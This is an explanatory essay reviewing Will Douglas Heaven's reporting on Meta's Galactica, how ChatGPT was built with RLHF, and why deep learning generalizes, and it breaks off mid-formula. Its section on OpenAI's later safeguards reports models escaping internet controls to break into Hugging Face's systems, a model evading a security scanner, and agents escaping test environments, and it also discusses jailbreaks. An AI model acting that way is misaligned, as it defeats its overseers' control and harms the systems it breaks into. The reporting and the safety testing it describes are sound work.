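# Will Douglas Heaven's reporting on large language models at MIT Technology Review

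## Will Douglas Heaven and the Galactica article of November 2022

Will Douglas Heaven is the senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review. He has a doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London and a master's in philosophy from University College London. Before joining the magazine, he was chief technology editor at New Scientist and founding editor of Future Now, a BBC site about technology and geopolitics, according to his biographies at SXSW London and MIT Technology Review. He has written many articles about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, including four published between November 2022 and July 2024 on subjects ranging from a failed launch to an argument over what "AI" means. The earliest, *Why Meta's latest large language model survived only three days online*, appeared on 18 November 2022 and was about Galactica, a model for scientists that Meta,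 Facebook's parent company, had just withdrawn.

### How a language model works, and why it makes things up

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers split a vast body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feed the network a stretch of them, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. They then adjust the network's parameters, the numerical values inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over billions of tokens, this increases the sum of log p(next token | tokens before it) across the training text. The network writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text, and repeating.

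That quantity doesn't measure truth. If a fact appears thousands of times in the training text, the true continuation is usually also the most likely one, and the model gets it right. If the fact appears once or never, the model still produces something of the right form, such as a plausible surname, title or year. Researchers call this hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or invented. The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2022) wrote in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* that a model can make up facts and still do well on its training objective.

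Heaven had a settled view of large language models before Meta launched Galactica. In July 2020 OpenAI gave selected users access to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, up from its predecessor's 1.5 billion. Heaven (2020), in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, admired the results, which included a pastiche of Jerome K. Jerome and working code for web pages. He attributed them to "excellent engineering, not genuine smarts", and described the model as gluing together snippets from a huge scrapbook on demand. But he also conceded that exactly what goes on inside GPT-3 "isn't clear". If nobody knows what the network computes, the scrapbook description and the headline's claim of mindlessness are both guesses.

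### What Meta built

Galactica came from Papers with Code, a small team inside Meta's AI research division. Most language models of the time were trained on whatever text their makers could collect from the web. The team wanted to find out whether a smaller, carefully chosen collection would work better for science. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a training set of 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million papers. The rest was mostly computer code, reference works and databases of things like proteins and chemical compounds. Heaven's article gives 48 million as the total for articles, websites, textbooks and encyclopedias, but in the team's own breakdown that figure covers only the papers. The largest version of the model had 120 billion parameters and went through the collection about four times.

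The Galactica team put special markers around every citation in the training text, so that a user could write a sentence, add the opening marker, and have the model fill in a fitting paper. They tried identifying papers by title and by an arbitrary code. Titles gave more accurate predictions but led to more hallucination in the smaller models, since a title is ordinary text and a network can compose a new one. The team noted this trade-off and chose titles, so the invented references that embarrassed Meta in November were a known failure of the method.

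The team wrote in the paper's abstract that Galactica "can store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge," but in the introduction they wrote only that language models "can potentially" do so. They hoped such models would replace search engines as the way people access the scientific literature. They used Galactica to help write the paper, including to suggest missing citations.

Heaven's article left out how the model did on benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Taylor and colleagues reported these scores, among others:

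| Test | Galactica (largest version) | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out 434 well-known equations, given their names | 68.2% | GPT-3: 49.0% |
| Predicting the products of chemical reactions | 43.1% | GPT-3: 35.1% |
| Assigning minerals to their groups | 29.4% | GPT-3: 18.3% |
| Recalling biomedical facts (BioLAMA) | 8.0% | BLOOM: 9.7% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics (MMLU) | 41.3% | Chinchilla: 35.7% |
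| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 20.4% | PaLM: 8.8%; Minerva: 33.6% |

PaLM, from Google, had more than four times as many parameters, so beating it on MATH was a real achievement. (Minerva, which did better still, was PaLM after fine-tuning, or further training, on a smaller set of mathematical text.) But Galactica still failed four in five of the MATH problems. It also got nearly a third of the famous equations wrong, and typeset them as cleanly as the correct ones. The omission made Heaven's article less fair to the researchers, though I doubt the table would have made readers trust the model much more.

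### Three days online

The public demo opened on 15 November 2022. Meta advertised a model that could summarise papers, solve mathematics problems, write wiki articles and scientific code, and annotate molecules and proteins. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further on Twitter, writing that when a user types in a text, "Galactica will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

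Within hours, scientists were posting Galactica's mistakes. It made up papers and sometimes attributed them to real authors. It produced wiki articles on the history of bears in space as readily as on the speed of light. Heaven pointed out that anyone can tell the article about bears is false, but errors in an unfamiliar subject are much harder to see. Academics writing in The Conversation asked the demo to explain concepts from their own fields. It used the right buzzwords but got details wrong, for example by mixing up two related algorithms. The academics also noted complaints that the demo blocked politically tinged queries but produced hate speech.

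Some of the output was fine. One user asked for a Wikipedia article on word embeddings, a standard technique for representing words as lists of numbers, and got a competent summary, though it called itself a "paper". Meta's information page for the model, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, warns that the model often hallucinates, that good training data does not prevent this, and that the problem is worse for less popular and less cited concepts. Word embeddings are among the most heavily cited concepts in computer science, so the contrast with Galactica's worse output fits this warning.

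Meta took the demo down on 17 November. In an article published afterwards, Heaven called Galactica "a mindless bot that cannot tell fact from fiction", and said the same of all language models. The article also cast doubt on whether such models would ever store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge. It accused Meta of hubris and of a blind spot about a large body of research on the technology's flaws, and predicted that the big companies would not stop.

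### Who withdrew it, and was Meta reckless?

The fullest defence of Galactica from the time is LeCun's, in the comments under the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work he hypes*. LeCun argued that Galactica was a research project, never a product, and that people should think of it as a "super predictive keyboard". He said the Papers with Code team was so distraught at the public reaction that it decided to take the demo down, without instruction from management, marketing or public relations. He complained that critics had entered prompts about the benefits of antisemitism or of eating crushed glass and then declared the results a danger to society, which he likened to banning kitchen knives because people can stab with them. Gelman replied that if a demo is meant to find weaknesses, those prompts are a legitimate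 way to find them. Gelman seems right about this, and LeCun's comparison to a keyboard is also hard to reconcile with his tweet about generating a whole paper.

Ng agreed that the authors had withdrawn the model, but described the withdrawal as a quick, good-faith response to the community's concerns. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, gave a third version to VentureBeat (2023), saying that Meta pulled the demo so that people would not be misled into using it. These accounts could all be true of the same decision, since the team was part of Meta, but they differ on the motive. In LeCun's account, a handful of upset researchers had had enough. He wrote much closer to the event than Pineau and was more specific about who decided, though he was defending his colleagues.

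The most useful account of whether the release was reckless comes from Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, and was reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023). Taylor concluded that the team "should have known better". It had eight people, about a tenth of what other labs put on such models. They were overstretched, "lost situational awareness", and released a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) without checks. They had foreseen the criticisms and put four disclaimers about hallucination on the demo. They also wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask so they could train later models on them.

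This supports much of Heaven's criticism and corrects the rest. The researchers had no blind spot about hallucination, because they had warned of it in writing. The failure was in releasing the model without taking proper account of a known flaw, and the advertising made it worse. Pineau remembered a "low-key release", but LeCun's tweet does not read that way. Ng admired the technical work but would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the release, perhaps through trials with limited access.

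The prediction that companies would not stop came true two weeks later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In February 2023 Meta released Llama, a general language model, and this time made researchers fill in a form to get it, a precaution that LeCun blamed on the "vitriol" over Galactica. Someone leaked the model within a week, and by July Meta had a commercial version.

### Invented references since 2022

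LeCun was surprised that anyone expected a flood of scientific misinformation. Researchers have since measured one part of it, fabricated citations. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two studies, each covering about 2.5 million papers. Topaz and colleagues, writing in The Lancet, found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues looked at four collections of papers from several fields and estimated about 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. These totals are too far apart to rely on either as the true level, but both studies found a steep rise.

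Researchers who work on language models are no more careful than anyone else. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented citation. Half of those papers were at the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which checked each suspect reference by hand, found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of one computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

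Careless humans probably invented some of the references, but the pattern points to AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers with more of those signs.

These figures support the practical half of Heaven's claim. Language models still produce references to papers that do not exist, and the references get past authors, reviewers and editors, as he feared would happen in subjects that readers do not know well. The figures don't show that models have become less reliable. Many more people now write with them, so the number of made-up references in published papers can rise even while the rate per answer falls. "Flood" is still too strong a word for a rate of one biomedical paper in 277.

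### Whether language models can do science

The doubt about reasoning has fared much worse. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee set an unreleased version of the company's language model, Claude, to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a particular function. The hypothesis governs how precisely one can count the prime numbers up to a given size. The attempt failed, but *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model raised the minimum share of the function's zeros that mathematicians can prove obey the hypothesis. In September an internal OpenAI model settled one of the most famous problems in mathematics by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* also reports rumours about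 where the proof came from, which OpenAI denied.

Then, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. By his account, he supplied the plan, which was to combine two quite different ideas that he had seen work together in a simpler setting, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. As an example, he describes how Claude adapted an older argument by Stepanov that the proof builds on. Stepanov's argument settled an analogous problem using multiplicity, roughly the number of times a root repeats, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed using a long chain of theta lifts (operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another) instead, with a length equal to the square root of the length of the sum over primes under study. Alpöge expected that line to astonish other mathematicians.

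The proof is correct. It consists of some 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Dozens of people compiled the code, several independently written checkers accepted it, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The number theorist Michael Rubinstein separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

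Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks whom Heaven had quoted in 2022, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) also insisted that AI could not have done it alone, since an exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the work for months. This is a fair point about credit, and Alpöge's own account supports it, but it does little to support the older doubt about whether language models could reason with scientific knowledge at all. Drawing on a huge range of existing mathematics and finding the step that connects it is combining and reasoning by any ordinary standard. The proof doesn't vindicate Galactica, the model Meta released, because Claude has had a great deal of training beyond text prediction and Galactica had not.

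It also leaves room for Heaven's other complaint. Nobody has to trust Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean rejects a false step however fluent it is. A reference list gets no such check unless somebody looks up each entry. Most of science is closer to the reference list, since no program can certify a summary of the literature on a disease. Even the proof has been checked more fully than it has been understood. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

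## The March 2023 account of how ChatGPT was built

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica, and within three months tens of millions of people had used it. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, published on 3 March 2023, Heaven (2023) asked four of the people who made the chatbot how that had happened. John Schulman had cofounded OpenAI, and Jan Leike led its alignment team, which works on getting AI to do what its users want and nothing more. Liam Fedus was a scientist on the project, and Sandhini Agarwal worked on policy. The article consists mostly of their answers, which Heaven edited for length and linked with short explanations. He quoted nobody from outside OpenAI.

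ChatGPT's success had surprised all four. OpenAI had seen it as a "research preview", a more polished version of two-year-old technology that would also gather public feedback. Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed little difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and earlier models. Leike said the same basic models had been available for almost a year through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers use a model in their own software. They attributed the difference to adding conversational data to the fine-tuning and to the chat window, where users could get what they wanted by going back and forth with the model. Even so, Leike said of the craze that "we don't understand. We don't know."

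Developers had access to much the same model through the API for a year and no craze followed, which is good evidence that raw ability wasn't enough. It's harder to say which of the changes mattered most, because OpenAI made them all at once and had never pitched one of these models to the general public before.

### Learning from human preferences

Heaven calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) ChatGPT's "secret sauce", but the method was already public. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had described it a year earlier, for a model named InstructGPT.

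OpenAI's researchers were trying to fix an obvious weakness in models that only predict text. When they asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, but GPT-3 wrote more requests for stories, which is a plausible way to continue a page of writing prompts.

In the first of three training steps, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to requests. The contractors made up some of the requests, and others came from people trying out earlier models. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these examples.

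Next, the contractors ranked four to nine answers that the models had written for each request, which gave between six and 36 pairs to compare. The team used the rankings for about 33,000 requests to train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a request and an answer and outputs a single number.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If it gives the first a reward of r₁ and the second r₂, it in effect predicts that a contractor will prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Its error, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the contractor chose. With rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted probability is 0.73. If the contractor chose the first answer, the loss is 0.31. If the contractor chose the second, which had a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a much larger adjustment, lowering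 the first reward and raising the second.

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. The rewards predict which answer a contractor would pick. They don't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms, or how true it is, and a contractor who misses an invented reference may well pick the answer that contains it.

In the last step, the fine-tuned model answers about 31,000 requests with no human involved. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Too much of this training produces answers that fit the reward model's quirks rather than people's preferences. The team therefore subtracted a penalty of β × log(p_new / p_old) from the score, where p_new is the answer's probability under the current model, p_old is its probability after the first step, and β sets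 the penalty's strength. The penalty for an answer that has become ten times as likely is 2.3β. The team also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, because RLHF had made the model worse on several benchmarks.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers included worked examples in GPT-3's prompt. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as big. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the hallucination rate fell from 41% to 21%. The fine-tuning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The results on harm were weaker. Toxic output fell by about a quarter, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language, and bias did not improve. When the researchers asked for toxic text,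 InstructGPT wrote much more of it than GPT-3 did, presumably because it was better at following instructions.

The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Their tastes and OpenAI's instructions shaped how the models write. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told the contractors to reward humility. Leike gave Heaven a better-known example, the line "As a language model trained by OpenAI". Nobody at OpenAI wrote it into ChatGPT. Human raters ranked answers like that highly, and the model learned to use it.

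Heaven makes one technical slip when he describes InstructGPT as an earlier fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned their InstructGPT models from GPT-3. OpenAI later also used the name for models built on GPT-3.5, which probably caused the confusion. The slip makes ChatGPT look like a slightly smaller step from the published research than it was.

### The team's case for release

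Schulman told Heaven that "you can't wait until your system is perfect to release it". The team's biggest worry was that ChatGPT made things up. But InstructGPT and other language models were already out, so Schulman thought ChatGPT would be "good to go" as long as it was more factual and safer than those models. The team's "limited evaluations" suggested it was slightly better on both. Agarwal said GPT-3.5 was already known to be "safe enough", and that it also produced all the unwanted outputs they found in ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff and some outside groups had also tried to break the model, and trusted users had tested early versions for a few months.

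This argument is sound if the people who use the new model would otherwise have used the old one, but most of ChatGPT's users would have used neither. InstructGPT's hallucination rates give a rough illustration. At a rate of 41%, a million answers include 410,000 with something made up. At 21%, a hundred million answers include 21 million, so the number of bad answers rises about fiftyfold even though the rate halves. The number of good answers rises even more, from 590,000 to 79 million, so the release may still have been worth it. The team's comparison couldn't settle that because it left out how many people would use the model and who they were. A teenager doing homework may not expect mistakes the way a programmer testing an API does. A bigger audience also includes more people who enjoy looking for ways around the safeguards and posting what works.

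The insiders attributed ChatGPT's popularity to its ease of use but judged its risks by the underlying model, as if ease of use didn't affect those risks. Agarwal came close to acknowledging the connection when she told Heaven that the context of use really matters, and that a search engine needs to behave differently from a playful chatbot.

In the team's defence, hardly anyone expected so many users. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023, in a passage that Willison quotes, that employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days. The comparison with GPT-3.5 was reasonable for an audience of 100,000. Still, a waitlist would have been a simple protection against a bad forecast. OpenAI had used one to admit API users for most of the InstructGPT project and could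 have done the same with ChatGPT, though feedback would have come more slowly.

### OpenAI's rules four years later

OpenAI has since adopted a stricter test than whether a new model is a bit safer than the last one. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Some of the old reasoning remains, though, because the same version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards.

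OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes three stages for a model: research, use by staff, and release to the public. The model has to pass a safety review before each move. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the tests in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests how it behaves on replayed records of real programming jobs. Before the public can use it, OpenAI attacks it with automated tools and looks again at every kind of warning that monitors raised during staff use. Outside parties also test the most capable models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

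The danger has also changed since 2022, when the team worried about what ChatGPT might write. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Asking whether a model is safer than those already on the market doesn't help in such a case, because the harm came before any decision about release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and monitors everything they do.

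Leike told Heaven that it is very hard to foresee what will go wrong once a system "hits the real world", so the team put a lot of emphasis on watching for problems and reacting to them. OpenAI was still doing this in 2026, when a model in internal use got around a security scanner. The company paused use of the model and built new tests from the incident, much as Agarwal's team had added users' tricks to ChatGPT's training and test data.

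Many of those tricks were jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In 2023 the team was using one chatbot to attack another and training ChatGPT on the attacks that worked. Leike was "very optimistic" that this would make jailbreaking a lot harder, but wasn't sure the problem would ever go away entirely. Jailbreaks still exist, and largely because OpenAI can't rely on its models to refuse, it now adds separate classifiers that block dangerous requests, searches across accounts for people who got through, and offers some of its strongest cybersecurity and biology tools only to users it has vetted.

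The newer rules also have gaps. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that recommends safeguards. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. The rules focus more on catastrophes than on ordinary mistakes that reach an enormous audience, a risk the 2022 comparison missed. Most of what the public knows about these rules still comes from OpenAI, though that is starting to change. Leike mentioned only "external groups" in 2023, whereas OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards. On the day OpenAI published its account of the three stages, EconoTimes reported that California was suing the company over at least 80 incidents in which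 its agents had escaped test environments.

### What the four insiders left out

Heaven's interviews are most valuable where the speakers make unflattering admissions that a company press release would have left out. Schulman conceded that the evaluations were limited and that the team could have made better choices about training data, which might have reduced the arguments over ChatGPT's politics. Leike said that ChatGPT "fails a lot". But Heaven rarely pushed back in print, and readers in March 2023 could already have known about one large omission.

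Six weeks earlier, Perrigo (2023) had reported in TIME on how OpenAI made ChatGPT less toxic, in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, some describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture in graphic detail, to Sama, an outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. The workers labelled the passages for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Perrigo had seen payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents, and had interviewed four of the employees. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that could filter toxic text out of ChatGPT's answers and future training data. This labelling was separate from the ranking in RLHF. Heaven doesn't mention the labelling in his article, or say who did the ranking, where they worked or what they earned.

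The people who built the chat window are also missing from the account, which is odd because the four gave it so much credit. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI*, an engineering manager at OpenAI said that a few engineers, designers and researchers took over a room with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and ran the project like a start-up. The Verge (2024) later reported that Schulman made the final decision to launch with two weeks of November left, and that the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to get ready. The rush was less reckless than it sounds, because much of the system already existed by then and about a tenth of the early testers were using it every day.

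Other accounts make the launch look less relaxed than Heaven's article does. Leike said that "everybody at OpenAI" had sat down and tried to break the model. Hao and Warzel, who drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, found that many staff outside the project, some of them in safety roles, didn't notice that ChatGPT had come out. Both could be true if the testing happened well before the launch, though "everybody" was probably an exaggeration. None of the four mentioned the commercial motive, either. According to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, some employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, went ahead partly in the hope of beating a competitor.

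Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety culture and processes at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had at times struggled to get the computing power it needed. He was mainly worried about preparing for much more capable models and was not judging the release of ChatGPT. But he also wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, which an employee is unlikely to tell a reporter on the record.

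## The March 2024 article on why language models work

A year after the ChatGPT interviews, Heaven took up the question of why language models work in *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, published in MIT Technology Review on 4 March 2024. He talked to researchers who study deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and wrote that "nobody knows exactly how—or why—it works". He reported that the field's rapid progress had come more from trial and error than from understanding. Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, compared its recipes to incantations.

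Heaven conflates three questions in the article: why a trained model does well on cases that were not in its training data (generalization), what it computes internally, and which abilities the next model will have. Answering one may not help answer the others. For example, a theory could prove that a model will get new sums right without explaining how it adds, and we could know exactly how it adds but still be unable to predict whether the next model will write good proofs. Most of the article is about generalization, but its warnings about safety depend more on the other two questions.

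### Grokking

The article opens with an accident at OpenAI, where Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards were trying to teach models arithmetic and left some experiments running for days instead of hours. When they came back, models that had only memorised their examples could solve new ones. They and their colleagues named this grokking.

The clearest case in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) is division modulo 97. In this arithmetic the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap round, like the hours on a clock, and x/y is the number that gives x when you multiply it by y. So 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. Dividing each of the 97 numbers by each of the 96 that aren't zero gives 9,312 equations. The team trained a network on a random half of them and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after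 4.

The network got nearly all its training equations right in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of its parameters. On the other half of the equations, which it wasn't trained on, it showed very little improvement until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million.

Heaven describes grokking as a lightbulb switching on, but the improvement took several hundred thousand steps and looks abrupt only when the steps are plotted on a logarithmic scale. "Language model" is also a loose term for a network with about 400,000 parameters trained only on equations. The network learned to fill in a finite table, which is much narrower than learning to add any two numbers.

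The researchers also chose conditions that made the delay longer. For this run they left out weight decay, a standard technique that pulls the parameters towards zero during training. In other runs it was the most effective way of getting a network to generalize from less data. Long delays were typical only when the training set was barely big enough. On one task, when the network was trained on 25–30% of the table, taking away another 1% of the data added 40–50% to the typical training time. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose roughly together. One researcher asked Heaven whether anyone can be confident that a model has stopped learning. That is a good question about a network trained on half a table, but it is probably less of a concern for a model trained on a large share of the internet.

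Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to the size of the parameters. A network with large parameters can fit its training data but do badly on new cases until its parameters shrink to a middle range, which can take far longer than memorising. Using this account, they produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. Grokking is therefore poor evidence that large language models are especially mysterious.

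### Overfitting and double descent

Suppose you measure twenty points along a smooth curve, with a small error in each, and want to recover the curve. A straight line misses most of the points. A cubic, which has four adjustable numbers, or parameters, does well if the true curve is a cubic. A polynomial with twenty parameters can pass through every point exactly, but it fits the errors too and swings wildly between the points. Because of this problem, called overfitting, statistics textbooks taught that as a model gets more parameters, its error on new data falls and then rises in a U shape.

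Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in a blog post about their paper *Deep Double Descent*, went on to degree 1,000. Infinitely many polynomials of that degree pass through all the points, and the usual training method, gradient descent, picked one that stayed close to the true curve. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, had already found the same thing in a different kind of model. They fitted ten points with 40 adjustable numbers and then with 4,000. Both curves hit every point, but the second was visibly smoother, and a measure of the overall size of its coefficients fell from 695 to 159. When they did this with 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the error on new images peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit the data, and then fell below the bottom of the old U. They called the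 pattern double descent. (Heaven describes the curve as W-shaped, but a W would end with another rise.)

Belkin's explanation, which Heaven reports well, is a kind of Occam's razor. The more parameters a model has, the more curves it can draw through the data, and the smoothest of them is often the best. But something has to select the smooth one, so extra parameters help most when the training method is already biased towards simple answers. A reader of the blog post pointed out that the polynomials in the example had a built-in bias towards low degrees. When the reader rescaled them to remove it, the high-degree curve overfitted badly. The researchers agreed that this mattered, but noted that the new curve still did better than the one at the peak because it was fairly smooth apart from some narrow spikes.

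In their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in image recognition and translation. They also found it during training, when a single model's error fell, rose and fell again. Some translation models did worse with 4.5 times as much data, because the larger data set put them at the peak in error. Double descent was strongest when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the images. Without wrong labels, the peak often flattened into a plateau.

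Heaven mistakenly says that researchers dubbed double descent "benign overfitting". Benign overfitting is when a model fits its training data perfectly, including the errors, and still does well on new cases. Double descent describes how error on new cases falls, rises and falls again across many models, or during the training of one. Where the error peaks, a model fits its training data perfectly but does very badly on new cases, so its overfitting is not benign. The title of a 2026 paper on image generators, *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, would be a contradiction if the two terms meant the same thing.

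A bigger problem is that double descent may have little to do with large language models. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size. One likely reason is that standard precautions, such as stopping training early, remove the peak. Heaven calls double descent the best-known example of big models defying textbook statistics, but most of the evidence for it came from much smaller models.

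### The quarrel over what double descent means

Heaven reports two attempts to explain these results. Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge thinks grokking and double descent are the same phenomenon. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, describe a network as a set of patterns that develop at different speeds. The network first learns rules of thumb, which work fairly well on new data, and then memorises examples, which doesn't help with new data. Slow patterns that generalize well develop last, and training eventually favours them, so accuracy on new data rises, falls and rises again. In grokking, the rules of thumb are nearly useless, so accuracy stays low until the slow pattern develops. The division task has one such rule, that zero divided by anything is zero. It covers only 96 of the 9,312 equations, and the network learned it early,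 which explains a small bump in the original results that Power and colleagues had not mentioned.

If making a network bigger works like training it for longer, grokking should also appear as size increases. Davies and colleagues found that it did when they trained networks of different widths for 400,000 steps each. But their model has several adjustable numbers for every pattern, so it can fit many different curves, and it can't predict which pattern in a new task will be learned slowly. It also has trouble explaining weight decay, which speeds up grokking but can stop a network from learning slow patterns in double descent. The researchers could only speculate about why.

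Alicia Curth, a statistician also at Cambridge, told Heaven that she didn't like the idea of machine learning as magic that defies known laws. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined Belkin's experiments on simpler methods and found that in each experiment, the way of adding parameters changed partway along the graph. With decision trees, for example, Belkin's team first grew a single tree until it couldn't get any bigger, then averaged more and more trees. Growing a tree gives the usual U-shaped error curve, or part of one, while adding trees only reduces the error. The double descent comes from joining these two curves end to end, and Curth's team could move the peak or remove it by switching earlier.

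Curth and colleagues then replaced the raw number of parameters with an effective number. Each of these methods predicts by taking a weighted sum of the answers in the training data. The effective number is n × Σs², averaged over the test cases, where n is the number of training examples and s is the weight on each one. With 1,000 examples, a method that copies the nearest one has a single weight of 1, so it has 1,000 effective parameters. A method that averages the ten nearest has ten weights of 0.1, so it has 100. When they plotted error against the effective number, the curve was U-shaped again.

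Heaven says Curth and colleagues argued that double descent is "an illusion", which isn't quite right. The error really does fall twice as you add parameters, but their analysis removes the apparent conflict with classical statistics. Heaven also leaves out that they deliberately studied only methods other than deep learning, so his conclusion that large models "might conform to classical statistics just fine" was at that point an extrapolation from trees and regressions.

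Eight months later, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) provided some of the missing evidence in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*. They showed how to estimate a neural network's effective number of parameters by adding up a simple approximation of every training step. In both double descent and grokking, the odd behaviour coincided with a gap between the network's complexity on its training data and on new data. This supports Curth's view, as well as Langosco's hunch that one explanation should cover both. But the networks were small, and the method probably takes too much computation for very large ones.

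Researchers are still proposing explanations. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) treats grokking and double descent together, as Langosco did. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* appeared in November 2026.

### Is deep learning so mysterious?

The most direct reply to the article's theme is *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) by Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University, although he was answering the field in general. Wilson argues that theorists could have explained benign overfitting and double descent with tools that had existed for decades. Physicists described double descent as early as 1989. Wilson reproduces benign overfitting using a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. This polynomial fits a simple curve to simple data but can also fit pure noise.

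He relies on a type of guarantee that ignores the number of parameters. For a model's error rate, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

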